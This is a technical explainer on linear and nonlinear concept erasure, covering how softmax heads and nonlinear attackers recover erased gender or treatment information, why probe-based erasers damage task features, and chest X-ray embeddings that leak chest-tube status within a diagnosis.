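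Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, is also nonlinear. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. In this example, it gives class 1 a probability of 78% for the men at (1, 1) and 1% for the men at (−1, −1), an average of about 40%. For the women, the probability is 10.5% at both points. A logistic regression trained on the probabilities can therefore detect gender, though one trained on the scores can't. Multiplying all the weights by 3 raises the 78% to 99.5% without changing any prediction.

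A two-class head would also reveal some information about group membership. If it accepts only people whose h₁ + h₂ is above 1, it accepts half of the men and none of the women, and an attacker can guess the group correctly from its decisions 75% of the time. The two groups have equal means in these data, but a cutoff can still partly separate them. The extra classes raise the attacker's accuracy from 75% to 100%.

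### When the construction works

The general theorem applies when someone can choose K centers such that all the people nearest to any one center belong to the same group. The set of points nearest to a center is called a Voronoi cell. A K-class linear head can then predict which cell h is in, and the cell gives away the group. To see why, give class j the weights c_j, where c_j is its center, and the constant −‖c_j‖²/2. Its score is

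c_j·h − ‖c_j‖²/2 = ‖h‖²/2 − ‖h − c_j‖²/2.

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so the highest score belongs to the nearest center.

Any finite dataset meets this condition if K is large enough and no two people from different groups have identical representations, since each person can have their own cell. The theorem is therefore less informative when K is large, because the head could memorize the dataset. It matters most when a few cells are enough and the same cells work for new people.

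A classifier with many classes can also fully reveal an attribute that a single cutoff barely detects. From left to right, the points in the −2/+2 data are man, woman, woman, man. Suppose 100 evenly spaced points on a line repeat that pattern 25 times. The two groups still have the same mean, and the best single cutoff identifies gender correctly only 51% of the time. But a linear head with 100 classes can give every point its own class, so the predicted class reveals each person's gender.

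The construction works only if a single cutoff along some direction predicts the attribute better than chance, though the advantage can be as small as the 1 point in this example. If the two groups were equally large and no cutoff along any direction did better than 50%, the groups would have the same distribution along every direction. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, their full distributions would then be identical, and no classifier of any kind could recover the attribute.

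The theorem is also relevant to language models, because their last layer chooses among all the words in a vocabulary. Researchers test whether a model uses a concept by erasing the concept linearly and checking whether the model's predictions change. Ravfogel and colleagues accept a change as evidence that the concept mattered, but if the predictions don't change, the last layer may just have recovered the concept through softmax. To attribute a change to the concept, researchers also need a control, such as removing random directions, as Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did.

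### Gender in short biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both results on short biographies labeled with gender and profession. They used 255,710 biographies for training and 98,344 for testing. They took BERT's representation of each biography, reduced it to 256 numbers, and used RLACE to remove gender.

For the two-class test, the researchers ran RLACE separately on 15 pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse or teacher and surgeon. Logistic regressions trained on the projected representations were less than 2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority class. The researchers then compared three sources of information about gender: the original representations, a two-class head trained to reveal gender, and an ordinary head trained to predict profession.

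The original representations contained a lot of gender information. After the projection, the head trained to reveal gender still revealed some of it, but much less. The ordinary profession head revealed far less still. In this test, linear erasure protected two-class predictions fairly well, although it relied on an approximation to the theorem's assumption.

Ravfogel and colleagues were puzzled that the head trained to reveal gender succeeded at all. Its boundary is linear, yet the logistic regressions they trained on the same representations had found only poor solutions. The −2/+2 data suggest an explanation. The researchers trained that head together with a second logistic step that reads its output:

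σ(β·σ(w·h) + γ),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Since the inner value never leaves that range, β and γ limit how confident the final answer can be, and mistakes cost less. On the −2/+2 data, with a constant added inside to move the cutoff to 1.5, such a network can answer nearly 100% "man" above the cutoff and 33% below it. Its average loss is then 0.69 bits, while a single logistic regression can't do better than 1 bit. If the biographies contain similar patterns, a logistic regression would miss them even though a linear boundary can use them.

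For the multiclass test, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear softmax heads with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes, each jointly with a logistic regression, to predict gender. The head assigned each biography a label, and the regression predicted gender from that label alone. The classes weren't professions, so the head could assign any label to any biography.

In every case they found a head whose labels revealed almost all the gender information, with V-information of about 1 bit when δ was 0.999. At that setting, each wrong guess adds about 10 bits of loss, so a score near 1 means the guesses were almost always right. In most cases, 4 or 8 classes were enough. The gender information left after RLACE therefore fell into a few large regions, and the head could recover it without memorizing individual biographies.

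### Ordinary heads

The multiclass experiment is strong evidence that a linear head can reveal gender after linear erasure, but much weaker evidence that a head trained for an ordinary task will. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their multiclass heads to predict gender, so each one was in effect a nonlinear attacker whose output was limited to a few labels. Its success after RLACE is unsurprising, since nonlinear attackers also recovered gender from the word vectors of Iskander and colleagues. Ravfogel and colleagues measured ordinary profession heads only for two professions at a time, where the leakage was small.

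Training rewards a profession head for separating biographies by gender only if doing so helps it predict professions. It might help somewhat, because some professions are mostly women and others mostly men, but then the true professions also indicate gender.

Belrose and colleagues came closer to testing an ordinary multiclass head when they refitted their profession classifier after LEACE and much of the true positive rate gap returned. But a purely linear score can also use differences between men and women within one profession, so this result doesn't establish that choosing the class with the highest score brought the gap back.

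To test this, an engineer could train an ordinary head with all the professions on the erased representations. She could then train one attacker on the head's predicted professions and another on the true professions, with random errors added to match the head's accuracy, as Wang and colleagues did. If the attacker does better with the predicted professions, the head's predictions probably reveal more than the task requires. The engineer should also train an attacker on the head's raw scores. If a linear attacker fails on the scores but succeeds on the predicted professions, the likely cause is the step that selects the highest score.

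### Erasing against nonlinear attackers

An eraser that defeated every nonlinear attacker would also protect against this construction, because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear computation. Existing methods come close on some data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested its method with several new attackers. One of its tests used tweets, with race as the attribute and mention prediction as the task. Always guessing the more common race would be right 50.1% of the time. A four-layer neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbor attacker 57.3%, while accuracy on the task stayed between 69% and 71%.

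The nearest-neighbor attacker classifies a tweet by the labels of the most similar tweets in its training data. With a single neighbor, it is the Voronoi construction with one cell for each training tweet. The nearest-neighbor attacker was the most accurate of the three here, so an engineer whose classification head has many classes should include one in her tests.

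## Probes that remove the wrong features

Erasure can also delete information that a classifier should keep. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued that a probe trained to predict gender will also use features that merely correlate with gender, such as indicators of profession. Projecting out the probe's direction then damages the profession features and leaves part of the gender features in place. They proved this for a simplified linear model and found similar damage in classifiers of real text. The proof doesn't establish how large the damage will be, and some of the damage they measured comes from the aim of erasing the attribute rather than from the probe.

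### Why the probe tilts

Kumar and colleagues divide the representation h into attribute features, which change when the attribute changes, and task features, which are the rest. They consider a removal successful if it deletes the attribute features and leaves the task features unchanged.

The model's assumptions favor the probe. The two kinds of feature are stored in separate entries of h, the encoder is frozen, and a linear rule on the attribute features alone predicts the attribute perfectly. Training maximizes the probe's margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest person's representation. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on such data if it trains long enough without a penalty on large weights.

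Suppose h = (m, g), where m is a profession feature and g is a gender feature, and 100 people fall into four groups:

| Group | Number of people | (m, g) before | (m, g) after one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Female surgeons | 10 | (1, −2) | (1.6, −0.8) |
| Male nurses | 10 | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 0.8) |
| Female nurses | 40 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

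A probe with weights (0, 1) reads only g and identifies everyone's gender. The people nearest its boundary are the male surgeons and female nurses, at a distance of 1. In both groups m has the same sign as g, so giving m a little weight moves them away from the boundary. With weights of about (0.1, 0.995), their distance grows to 1.095. The male nurses and female surgeons get closer, from 2 to 1.89, but they had room to spare. The margin keeps growing until all four groups are equally far away, which happens at

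w = (1, 2)/√5 ≈ (0.447, 0.894),

where the margin is 3/√5 ≈ 1.34. This probe is no more accurate than the one that reads only g, but training prefers it.

The general proof works the same way. Tilting the weight vector by a small angle t adds an amount proportional to t to the nearest people's distance from the boundary and subtracts an amount proportional to t². For small enough t, the amount added is larger, so the upright probe can't be the best one.

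### How restrictive the assumptions are

The proof assumes that some combination of task features separates the people nearest the probe's boundary by attribute. If the gender feature were 1 for all the men and −1 for all the women, any tilt would help two of the groups and hurt the other two equally, so the probe would not tilt. Kumar and colleagues show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the attribute feature is a single number.

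The condition is easier to meet in a real representation with hundreds of numbers. Usually only a few people lie exactly at the margin, and if there are more task features than such people, some combination of the features will almost always separate them. This can happen even if the task and the attribute are uncorrelated.

The other assumptions are less realistic. Encoders rarely keep task and attribute features in separate numbers, and attribute features rarely predict the attribute perfectly. When they predict it imperfectly, the problem is probably worse, because a probe can then gain accuracy by using the task features. The result's main weakness is that it guarantees only a nonzero weight on the task features, which could mean a tilt of a hundredth of a degree that does almost no harm.

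### What the projections do

Projecting w out of the example gives

m′ = 0.8m − 0.4g and g′ = −0.4m + 0.2g.

Suppose the head scores people for surgical jobs by reading only the first number. Before the projection, it gave every surgeon a score of 1, whatever their gender. After the projection, its scores depend on gender, with male surgeons getting 0.4 and female surgeons 1.6. An employer who shortlists everyone above 0.5 would reject all the male surgeons. A male surgeon with a stronger gender feature, g = 3, would score −0.4 and be mistaken for a nurse.

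The projection also leaves gender easy to read within each profession. Among surgeons, any cutoff between 0.4 and 1.6 on the first number separates the men from the women. Later projections can't restore the original features, because a projection maps many points to the same one.

After the first projection, all four groups lie on a single line, so a second projection moves everyone to (0, 0) and deletes profession along with gender. INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and projects out its weight vector, makes the second projection only if a new probe can still predict gender. A logistic regression couldn't do so here, because men and women now both average zero. If 90% of the men were surgeons and 90% of the women were nurses, the averages would differ and INLP would make the second projection. Kumar and colleagues prove that representations keep shrinking as long as new probes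 find new directions in which the representations have nonzero components.

LEACE can have the same problem, even though it doesn't train a probe. The average man in the example is at (0.6, 1.2) and the average woman is at (−0.6, −1.2), so the difference between the means also points along (1, 2).

### Why an adversary may prefer the wrong encoder

Adversarial training also depends on a probe, the adversary, because gradient reversal pushes the encoder away from whatever the adversary can use. The theorem on this method assumes that the original features are frozen and that the encoder adds one linear layer. This layer outputs a single number s, which is the input to both the classifier head and the adversary.

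Suppose the four groups are now at these positions (m, g): male surgeons at (1, 1), female surgeons at (2, −1), male nurses at (−2, 1) and female nurses at (−1, −1). The encoder that Kumar and colleagues want outputs s = m, which gives the head a margin of 1. Another encoder outputs s = (2m + g)/√5, which gives a margin of 1.34. Both put surgeons above zero and nurses below it, so an adversary that predicts gender from the sign of s makes the same predictions with either encoder. With the same group sizes, it is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show which encoder uses the gender feature, even though that encoder gives the head a larger margin.

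According to the second part of the theorem, the combined adversarial objective can also favor the wrong encoder under two more assumptions. The first is that the task label and the attribute agree for everyone at the head's margin. The second is that the attribute features of those people help the head more than the attribute features of people at the adversary's margin help the adversary. The second assumption would be hard to check in practice because it depends on the adversary's weight, which changes during training. In addition, a real adversary takes the whole representation as input, not just the number that the head uses.

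People could also disagree about which encoder is wrong. The second encoder uses the gender feature but gives every surgeon in the example a score of 1.34, while the first gives male surgeons 1 and female surgeons 2. Someone who wants equal scores within a profession would choose the second encoder, which counts as the failure under the theorem.

### Experiments with a classifier that ignores the attribute

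To test INLP, Kumar and colleagues used a method from Ravichander and colleagues. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same attribute value, such as tweets by women. Since the attribute didn't vary, it could not help the classifier predict the label during training, so a good removal method should not change the classifier's predictions.

The researchers used 10,000 examples from each of three real datasets. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". The other two were collections of tweets that Elazar and Goldberg had used. In one, the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the attribute was gender. In the other, the task was to predict sentiment, and the attribute was race. The main encoder was RoBERTa, a language model similar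 to BERT. A fourth dataset had 1,000 artificial sentences. The task was to detect number words, and the attribute was sentence length, which the researchers could change by adding or removing the word "pad".

They varied κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute label agree. A κ of 0.5 means the labels are uncorrelated, and a κ of 1 means they always match.

| Data | κ = 0.5 | Higher κ |
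|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | Task accuracy eventually fell to 50% | Fell to 50% sooner |
| MultiNLI | Stayed above chance | Fell to 50% |
| Tweets, gender and race | Stayed higher | Fell below 60% |

INLP users can stop when task accuracy starts to drop, but this can leave a classifier that relies on the attribute more than before. On the artificial sentences with κ at 0.8, changing only a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when accuracy first fell. The classifier hadn't used length before the removal. When Kumar and colleagues retrained the head after every projection, the shift at that stage was about 10 percentage points. Retraining also reduced the loss of accuracy, but the loss still exceeded 20% on all three datasets they tested this way when κ was above 0.8.

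These results are good evidence that INLP can corrupt a classifier that never used the attribute, but weaker evidence that a tilted probe causes the damage. RoBERTa's representations probably contained little information about negation in the first place, since a probe scored about 50% on them when κ was 0.5. At higher κ, the probe's accuracy rose with κ because the task label predicted the attribute. INLP could therefore bring the probe down to chance only by removing the task information, however well it chose its directions.

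In these experiments, accuracy fell after INLP even in classifiers that didn't use the removed information, so a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that a model used it. The random-direction control of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues wouldn't catch this problem, because random directions rarely coincide with task features. BERT's drop in accuracy after they projected out 41 directions could come partly from losing features that only correlate with grammatical relations.

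### Experiments with an adversary

On real text, researchers can't change an author's race and rerun the classifier. Kumar and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on the examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. Their spuriousness score compares this accuracy with that of a classifier trained without the correlation:

ψ = |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|.

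If the accuracies are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. On artificial sentences with some labels flipped at random, the score correlated with the results of directly changing the length, at 0.83 and 0.95. But the score also rises when a classifier simply becomes less accurate. Random guessing, at 50% accuracy, would score 0.375 against the same 80%, even though it doesn't use race.

On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score at every level of correlation but left it well above zero. On both sets of tweets, it made no significant difference. On the artificial sentences, ordinary training scored zero. Adversarial training also scored zero when all the labels were correct, but scored higher when 10% or 30% were wrong. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the reliance on length.

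Kumar and colleagues also applied the adversary to a clean MultiNLI classifier, and the classifier's score went up. The adversary may not have caused the increase, because they had trained the classifier on uncorrelated data before switching to correlated data, and ordinary training on the correlated data produced even higher scores than adversarial training did. The artificial sentences are better evidence against the adversary, because ordinary training on them didn't make the classifier rely on length at all.

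### Balancing the probe's data

The simplest remedy is to train the probe on data in which the task and the attribute are uncorrelated. With 25 people in each group of the first example, the average man would be at (0, 1.5) and the average woman at (0, −1.5). An eraser that uses the difference between the means would then remove only g.

Even with balanced or reweighted groups, a maximum-margin probe would stay tilted, because its boundary depends on where the people nearest to it are, not on how many people are in each group. In practice, engineers stop training earlier or penalize large weights, so balancing probably helps more than this suggests. Task accuracy did hold up better on the real datasets when κ was 0.5.

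Training the probe within one profession works for both kinds of eraser in the example. Male and female surgeons differ only in g, so the best probe for distinguishing them uses only g. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their gender probes on biographies this way. The engineer needs labels for both the task and the attribute, and she has to accept that profession will still predict gender. Other features that correlate with gender within a profession can still shift the probe's direction away from g.

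Ravfogel, who co-developed INLP, responded to Kumar and colleagues in a comment on the post *A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*. He granted that such constructions exist but wrote that the methods are "effective in practice". The results on biographies give him some support, because LEACE reduced the profession classifier's accuracy only slightly even though gender and profession are correlated in that data. Engineers can therefore judge the risk better from the correlation between labels in their own data than from the theorem alone.

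### Preserving the task signal with SPLINCE

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed an eraser for correlated labels. SPLINCE looks for a matrix P that satisfies

P·Cov(h, A) = 0 and P·Cov(h, Y) = Cov(h, Y).

LEACE meets only the first condition. The second protects the task signal. Of all the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representations least.

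In the surgeon example, with both labels coded as ±1, Cov(h, A) is (0.6, 1.2) and Cov(h, Y) is (1, 0.4). The two conditions then determine P completely, and the result is

P·h = (1.25m − 0.625g) · (1, 0.4).

The head now gives male surgeons 0.625 and female surgeons 2.5. Their average is 1, as it was before any erasure, whereas the ordinary projection lowered it to 0.64. But women still score four times as high as men in the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that some information about the attribute must remain within task labels whenever an eraser meets both conditions and the labels are correlated.

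SPLINCE's scores in this example are the ordinary projection's scores multiplied by 1.5625, so refitting the head could make up the difference. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in general, SPLINCE has no advantage over LEACE if engineers refit the head without a penalty on large weights. SPLINCE can help when the head is refit with such a penalty or stays fixed, as the last layer of a language model often does. It outperformed other erasers on a collection of biographies and on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes in how models interpret pronouns.

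### Separating the features first

Another approach is to separate the task from the attribute before erasing anything. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* measures how much harder one label is to predict after LEACE removes the other. It then learns a transformation of the representation that reduces this interference before applying an existing eraser. Accuracy in the worst-performing combination of task and attribute rose by an average of 21.89 points, while leakage stayed about the same. This suggests that some of the damage from ordinary erasers is avoidable.

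*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* aims to remove only the attribute without using task labels, and it reports better results than competing methods that use them. But even if its encoder hid gender completely and its decoder rebuilt every representation perfectly, the encoder's output could be useless for the task when gender and the task label are strongly correlated. In the surgeon example, each gender has one group of 40 and one group of 10. If every group gets a single code and the codes are equally common among men and women, male surgeons must share a code with female nurses, because those groups are the same size. The decoder can distinguish them because it also receives their gender, but a head that receives only the code can't distinguish surgeons from nurses.

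Kumar and colleagues suggest changing the training examples instead. Engineers can write pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute and train the classifier to represent both texts in each pair the same way. This requires no probe, and with good pairs it leaves the task features intact. However, it works only for the aspects of the attribute that the pairs cover. Good pairs can also be hard to write, since rewriting a tweet as if someone of another race had written it is much harder than adding "pad" to a sentence.

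## Chest X-ray embeddings that still reveal treatment within a diagnosis

Knowing the task label can make it possible to recover an erased attribute. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, Haijun He, Fei Li and colleagues used LEACE to erase evidence of a treatment from chest X-ray representations. The erased representations passed two common privacy checks, but an attacker who knew each patient's diagnosis could still often tell who had received the treatment. The researchers also proved that when a treatment and a diagnosis are associated, an eraser can hide the treatment from linear predictors both in the whole population and within each diagnosis only if it also destroys the linear information about the diagnosis.

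Hospitals can share representations of X-rays, usually called embeddings in this setting, instead of the X-rays themselves. Embeddings take up less space, and training new classifiers on them takes less computation. Suppose a hospital shares embeddings so that others can learn to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube to drain the air, and the tube is visible on the X-ray. Recipients don't need to know about this treatment, so the tube is the protected attribute A here and pneumothorax is the task label Y.

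The data were 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, on which experts had marked both conditions.

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the images without a tube. The association also appears outside this hospital. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* describes another collection, in which 73.3% of the pneumothorax images and 13.1% of the controls show a tube.

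### What the diagnosis gives away

Someone who knows the diagnosis can guess at the treatment without seeing the embedding. He, Li and colleagues call this imputation. Conditional leakage is what the embedding reveals about the treatment beyond what the diagnosis does, among patients with the same diagnosis.

To measure imputation, draw one random image with a tube and one without. If only one of them shows a pneumothorax, guess that it is the one with the tube, and otherwise toss a coin. Let π₁ be the share of tube images that show a pneumothorax, and π₀ the share among the other images. The guess is right with probability

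π₁(1 − π₀) + ½[π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀)] = ½ + (π₁ − π₀)/2.

This is the AUROC of the diagnosis as a predictor of the tube. With β = π₁ − π₀, and allowing for negative associations, the imputation ceiling is

½ + |β|/2.

In the Dunedin data β is about 0.77, so the ceiling is 0.886. If the embedding reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis, no attacker can exceed this ceiling. An attack that exceeds it therefore proves conditional leakage, but failing to exceed it doesn't rule leakage out.

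The distinction comes from privacy research. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attacks on trained models with guesses based only on general statistics and a person's other known details. On census records, always guessing the most common race would have been right 78% of the time. The guesses made without the model were right 82% of the time, and the best attack that queried the model was right 83% of the time, so almost all of the attack's accuracy was possible without the model.

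Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call the information in the task label "fundamental leakage", because sharing a label also reveals what it implies. They also prove that if every input leaves some doubt about its label, a representation that is useful for the task must reveal more about at least one other attribute than the label does. The theorem doesn't specify which attribute, so it leaves open whether a hospital could hide chest tubes in particular.

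### Why the two kinds of erasure conflict

If the embedding is linearly guarded within each diagnosis, the average of any linear score s = w·h + b depends only on the diagnosis. It is g₁ for images with a pneumothorax and g₀ for images without one, whether or not there is a tube.

A share π₁ of the tube images show a pneumothorax, so their average score is π₁g₁ + (1 − π₁)g₀. For images without a tube, the average is π₀g₁ + (1 − π₀)g₀. The difference between the two averages is

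β(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness across the whole population requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must then equal g₀, so the score doesn't separate the diagnoses on average. The same holds for every linear score, so an embedding that keeps a linear signal for pneumothorax can be linearly guarded in the whole population or within each diagnosis, but not both.

LEACE matches the averages for images with and without a tube across the whole population, so it has to create a difference between them within each diagnosis. Suppose a pneumothorax adds 1 to a score whether or not there is a tube, and images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube average 0. For the two overall averages to match, images with a tube must score 0.77 lower than images without one that have the same diagnosis. A treated pneumothorax then averages 0.23, and a tube without a pneumothorax averages −0.77.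 Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to guess who has a tube.

This is why SPLINCE, the eraser from Holstege and colleagues, still left gender readable within each profession in the earlier example. A perfect nonlinear eraser, which makes h independent of A, has the same problem, because the same argument applies to entire distributions of scores instead of their averages. As long as β isn't zero, such an embedding must either reveal A within some diagnosis or contain no information about the diagnosis.

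When the task and the attribute are unrelated, β is zero and the conflict disappears, but conditional leakage can still exist. Let Y and A be independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let h be their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For either value of A, h is 1 half of the time, so h alone reveals nothing about A. But anyone who knows both h and Y can work out A exactly.

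This h is useless by itself for predicting Y, so nobody would release it for that purpose. The earlier 90%-versus-60% example is milder and more realistic because h was still useful for the task.

### Two checks that the erased embeddings passed

He, Li and colleagues computed the embeddings with RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays that outputs 768 numbers per image. They fitted LEACE on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second set and tested them on a third. One attacker received only the embedding, and another also received the true diagnosis. The second attacker's score, the conditional AUROC, compares only images with the same diagnosis. For each attacker, they tried a logistic regression and a small neural network and kept whichever did better on validation data.

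The table shows the results as AUROCs. TC-LEACE is their own eraser, which the section describes below.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
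| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

A common check is to train a linear probe on the erased embeddings and see whether it does better than chance. On the images used to fit LEACE, the probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5 every time. LEACE guarantees this by making the group means equal on those images, which leaves a logistic regression nothing to separate the groups with. The result therefore doesn't show whether the erased attribute can still be predicted for new patients, by a nonlinear attacker, or among patients with the same diagnosis.

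Another check compares an attack with what the task label alone reveals, as Wang and colleagues did with dataset leakage. The attack on the erased embeddings scored an AUROC of 0.804, well below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, even though much of the information about tubes within each diagnosis remains. The score drops because about 80% of the pairs in this AUROC have different diagnoses, and LEACE makes those pairs harder by canceling the link between tubes and pneumothorax. An attacker that found the tube in every same-diagnosis pair would still score below 0.886 if it got fewer than 86% of the other pairs right.

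The 0.804 also underestimates how well tube status can be predicted from the erased embeddings. A neural network trained on the same embeddings to detect pneumothorax, with no information about tubes, ranked images by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880. Its output therefore predicted tube status better than the attacker trained to do so.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, relied on this kind of check for a system that transmits photographs as erased representations. The task was to detect smiles, and the protected attribute was gender. Their attacker identified gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% possible from the smile label alone, so they concluded that the representation revealed no more about gender than the task prediction does. But their attacker reached only 56.9% on a network with no privacy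 protection, which would therefore have passed the check too.

The conditional attack still reached an AUROC of 0.771 after LEACE (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). When the researchers shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis, 97.5% of attacks scored below 0.578. LEACE removed only about a quarter of the conditional leakage above chance.

This result comes from one hospital and one pair of labels. Images without a pneumothorax carry just over half of the weight in the conditional AUROC, but only 170 of them show a tube. That was too few to choose between attackers by their conditional scores, so the researchers used the unconditional scores instead. Still, the leak appears in both groups, as the linear attacker scored 0.604 among images with a pneumothorax and 0.608 among those without.

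### Linear erasure on new images

To test how well LEACE's guarantee holds on new data, He, Li and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for traits such as smiling and wearing eyeglasses. They tested 85 pairs of traits on embeddings from four general-purpose image encoders, with one trait in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to erase.

A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for every pair and encoder. On photographs of new people, a linear attacker averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, while a nonlinear attacker averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Almost all of the remaining information was therefore nonlinear, and an engineer using only linear probes would have missed it even when testing on new people.

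The small linear leak is what one would expect from sampling error in the group averages that LEACE equalizes. If an embedding has d numbers and the eraser uses n images, a share p of which have the attribute, a linear attacker could reach an AUROC of roughly

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With 768 numbers and equal groups, this gives 0.65 for 10,000 images and 0.55 for 100,000. The estimate is rough and probably too high, because the attacker also has to find the leftover direction from limited data.

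Most of the CelebA pairs are only weakly associated, and the conditional check adds little for them. The conditional and unconditional scores differed by only 0.003 on average, so an ordinary nonlinear attacker was enough to expose the leak. The gap grew with the strength of the association, so the conditional check matters most for cases like pneumothorax and chest tubes, where the label predicts much of the attribute.

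### Erasing within each diagnosis

LEACE removes everything that covaries with the tube, including the part that comes from the diagnosis. Let q be the share of images with a pneumothorax, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average embeddings with and without one. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares of images with a tube in those two groups, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances between the embedding and the tube within them. Then

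Cov(h, A) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The last term exists only because tubes are more common among patients with a pneumothorax. It points along the difference between the diagnoses, so removing it also removes information that helps distinguish them.

Task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, uses LEACE's formula to remove c₀ and c₁ but not the last term. The hospital needs labels for both the tube and the diagnosis to fit the eraser. After that, it can apply one formula to every embedding without knowing the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Eid and colleagues had a similar idea, but fitted a separate eraser for each task label and used a predicted label to choose between them.

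In the earlier example of surgeons and nurses, men and women in the same profession differed only in the gender feature g, so c₀ and c₁ both point along g. TC-LEACE therefore leaves the profession feature m unchanged, and every surgeon keeps a score of 1. It moves the 40 male surgeons at (1, 1) and the 10 female surgeons at (1, −2) to (1, 0.4), since their average g is (40 × 1 − 10 × 2)/50 = 0.4. It likewise moves all the nurses to (−1, −0.4). Someone who sees the embedding can still guess gender with 80% accuracy, but only because profession predicts it.

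On the X-rays, the linear classifier lost 0.176 AUROC with LEACE but only 0.042 with TC-LEACE. A nonlinear classifier benefited very little from TC-LEACE, since it had lost only 0.021 with LEACE. Conditional leakage was almost the same with both erasers, at 0.767 and 0.771, so TC-LEACE left the embeddings more useful than LEACE did but no more private. The label-based check would even have ranked TC-LEACE as the worse eraser, because it is designed to keep the link between the diagnosis and the tube.

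TC-LEACE doesn't always help. It left slightly more conditional leakage than LEACE with two other encoders, by 0.025 and 0.023. On CelebA, it preserved accuracy mainly for strongly associated pairs, and its overall advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Some of the leakage after TC-LEACE comes from sampling error. Each run had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers fitted both erasers on the same images they then attacked. After LEACE, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still beat chance, as the proof predicts, scoring 0.564 on images without a pneumothorax and 0.530 on images with one. After TC-LEACE, the scores were about chance, at 0.502 and 0.483.

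The neural network's conditional AUROC also fell in this analysis, to 0.740 after LEACE and to 0.655 after TC-LEACE, though 0.655 is still well above chance. A hospital that releases a fixed archive could therefore improve privacy by fitting TC-LEACE on the whole archive. But the attackers here had trained on patients outside the fitting data, and an attacker with labels for patients inside the archive might do better. No version of the method guarantees protection against nonlinear attackers, so the researchers recommend access restrictions and data use agreements where such attackers are a concern.

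### An eraser that adds information

Another method, described in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023), made the leak worse. It fits a linear regression that predicts each number in the embedding from the protected attributes, then subtracts the prediction. With a single yes-or-no attribute, this amounts to subtracting each group's average embedding from its members' embeddings. The method requires the protected attributes of every patient whose embedding it changes.

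In their tests, correcting the embeddings reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for predicting sex from 0.979 to 0.507. They concluded that protected attributes could not feasibly be predicted from the corrected embeddings, but they had tried only linear models.

He, Li and colleagues used this method to try to remove information about chest tubes from the embeddings, then tried to recover it with a neural network that was given the diagnosis. After the attempted removal, the network's conditional AUROC for detecting treatment within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and text.

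An embedding that contains only the diagnosis shows how this can happen. Let h be 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, so there is no conditional leakage. The average of h is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. After subtracting each group's average, the tube images have values of 0.12 or −0.88, and the others have values of 0.89 or −0.11. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe can't detect the tube. But the groups share no values, so each image's value still reveals whether it has a tube.

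LEACE can't add information in this way, because it applies the same formula to every patient regardless of the attribute. *Oracle LEACE*, a post from EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, describes a variant that does use each person's true attribute. It warns that this can increase the information available to nonlinear models and advises against training deep networks on the result.

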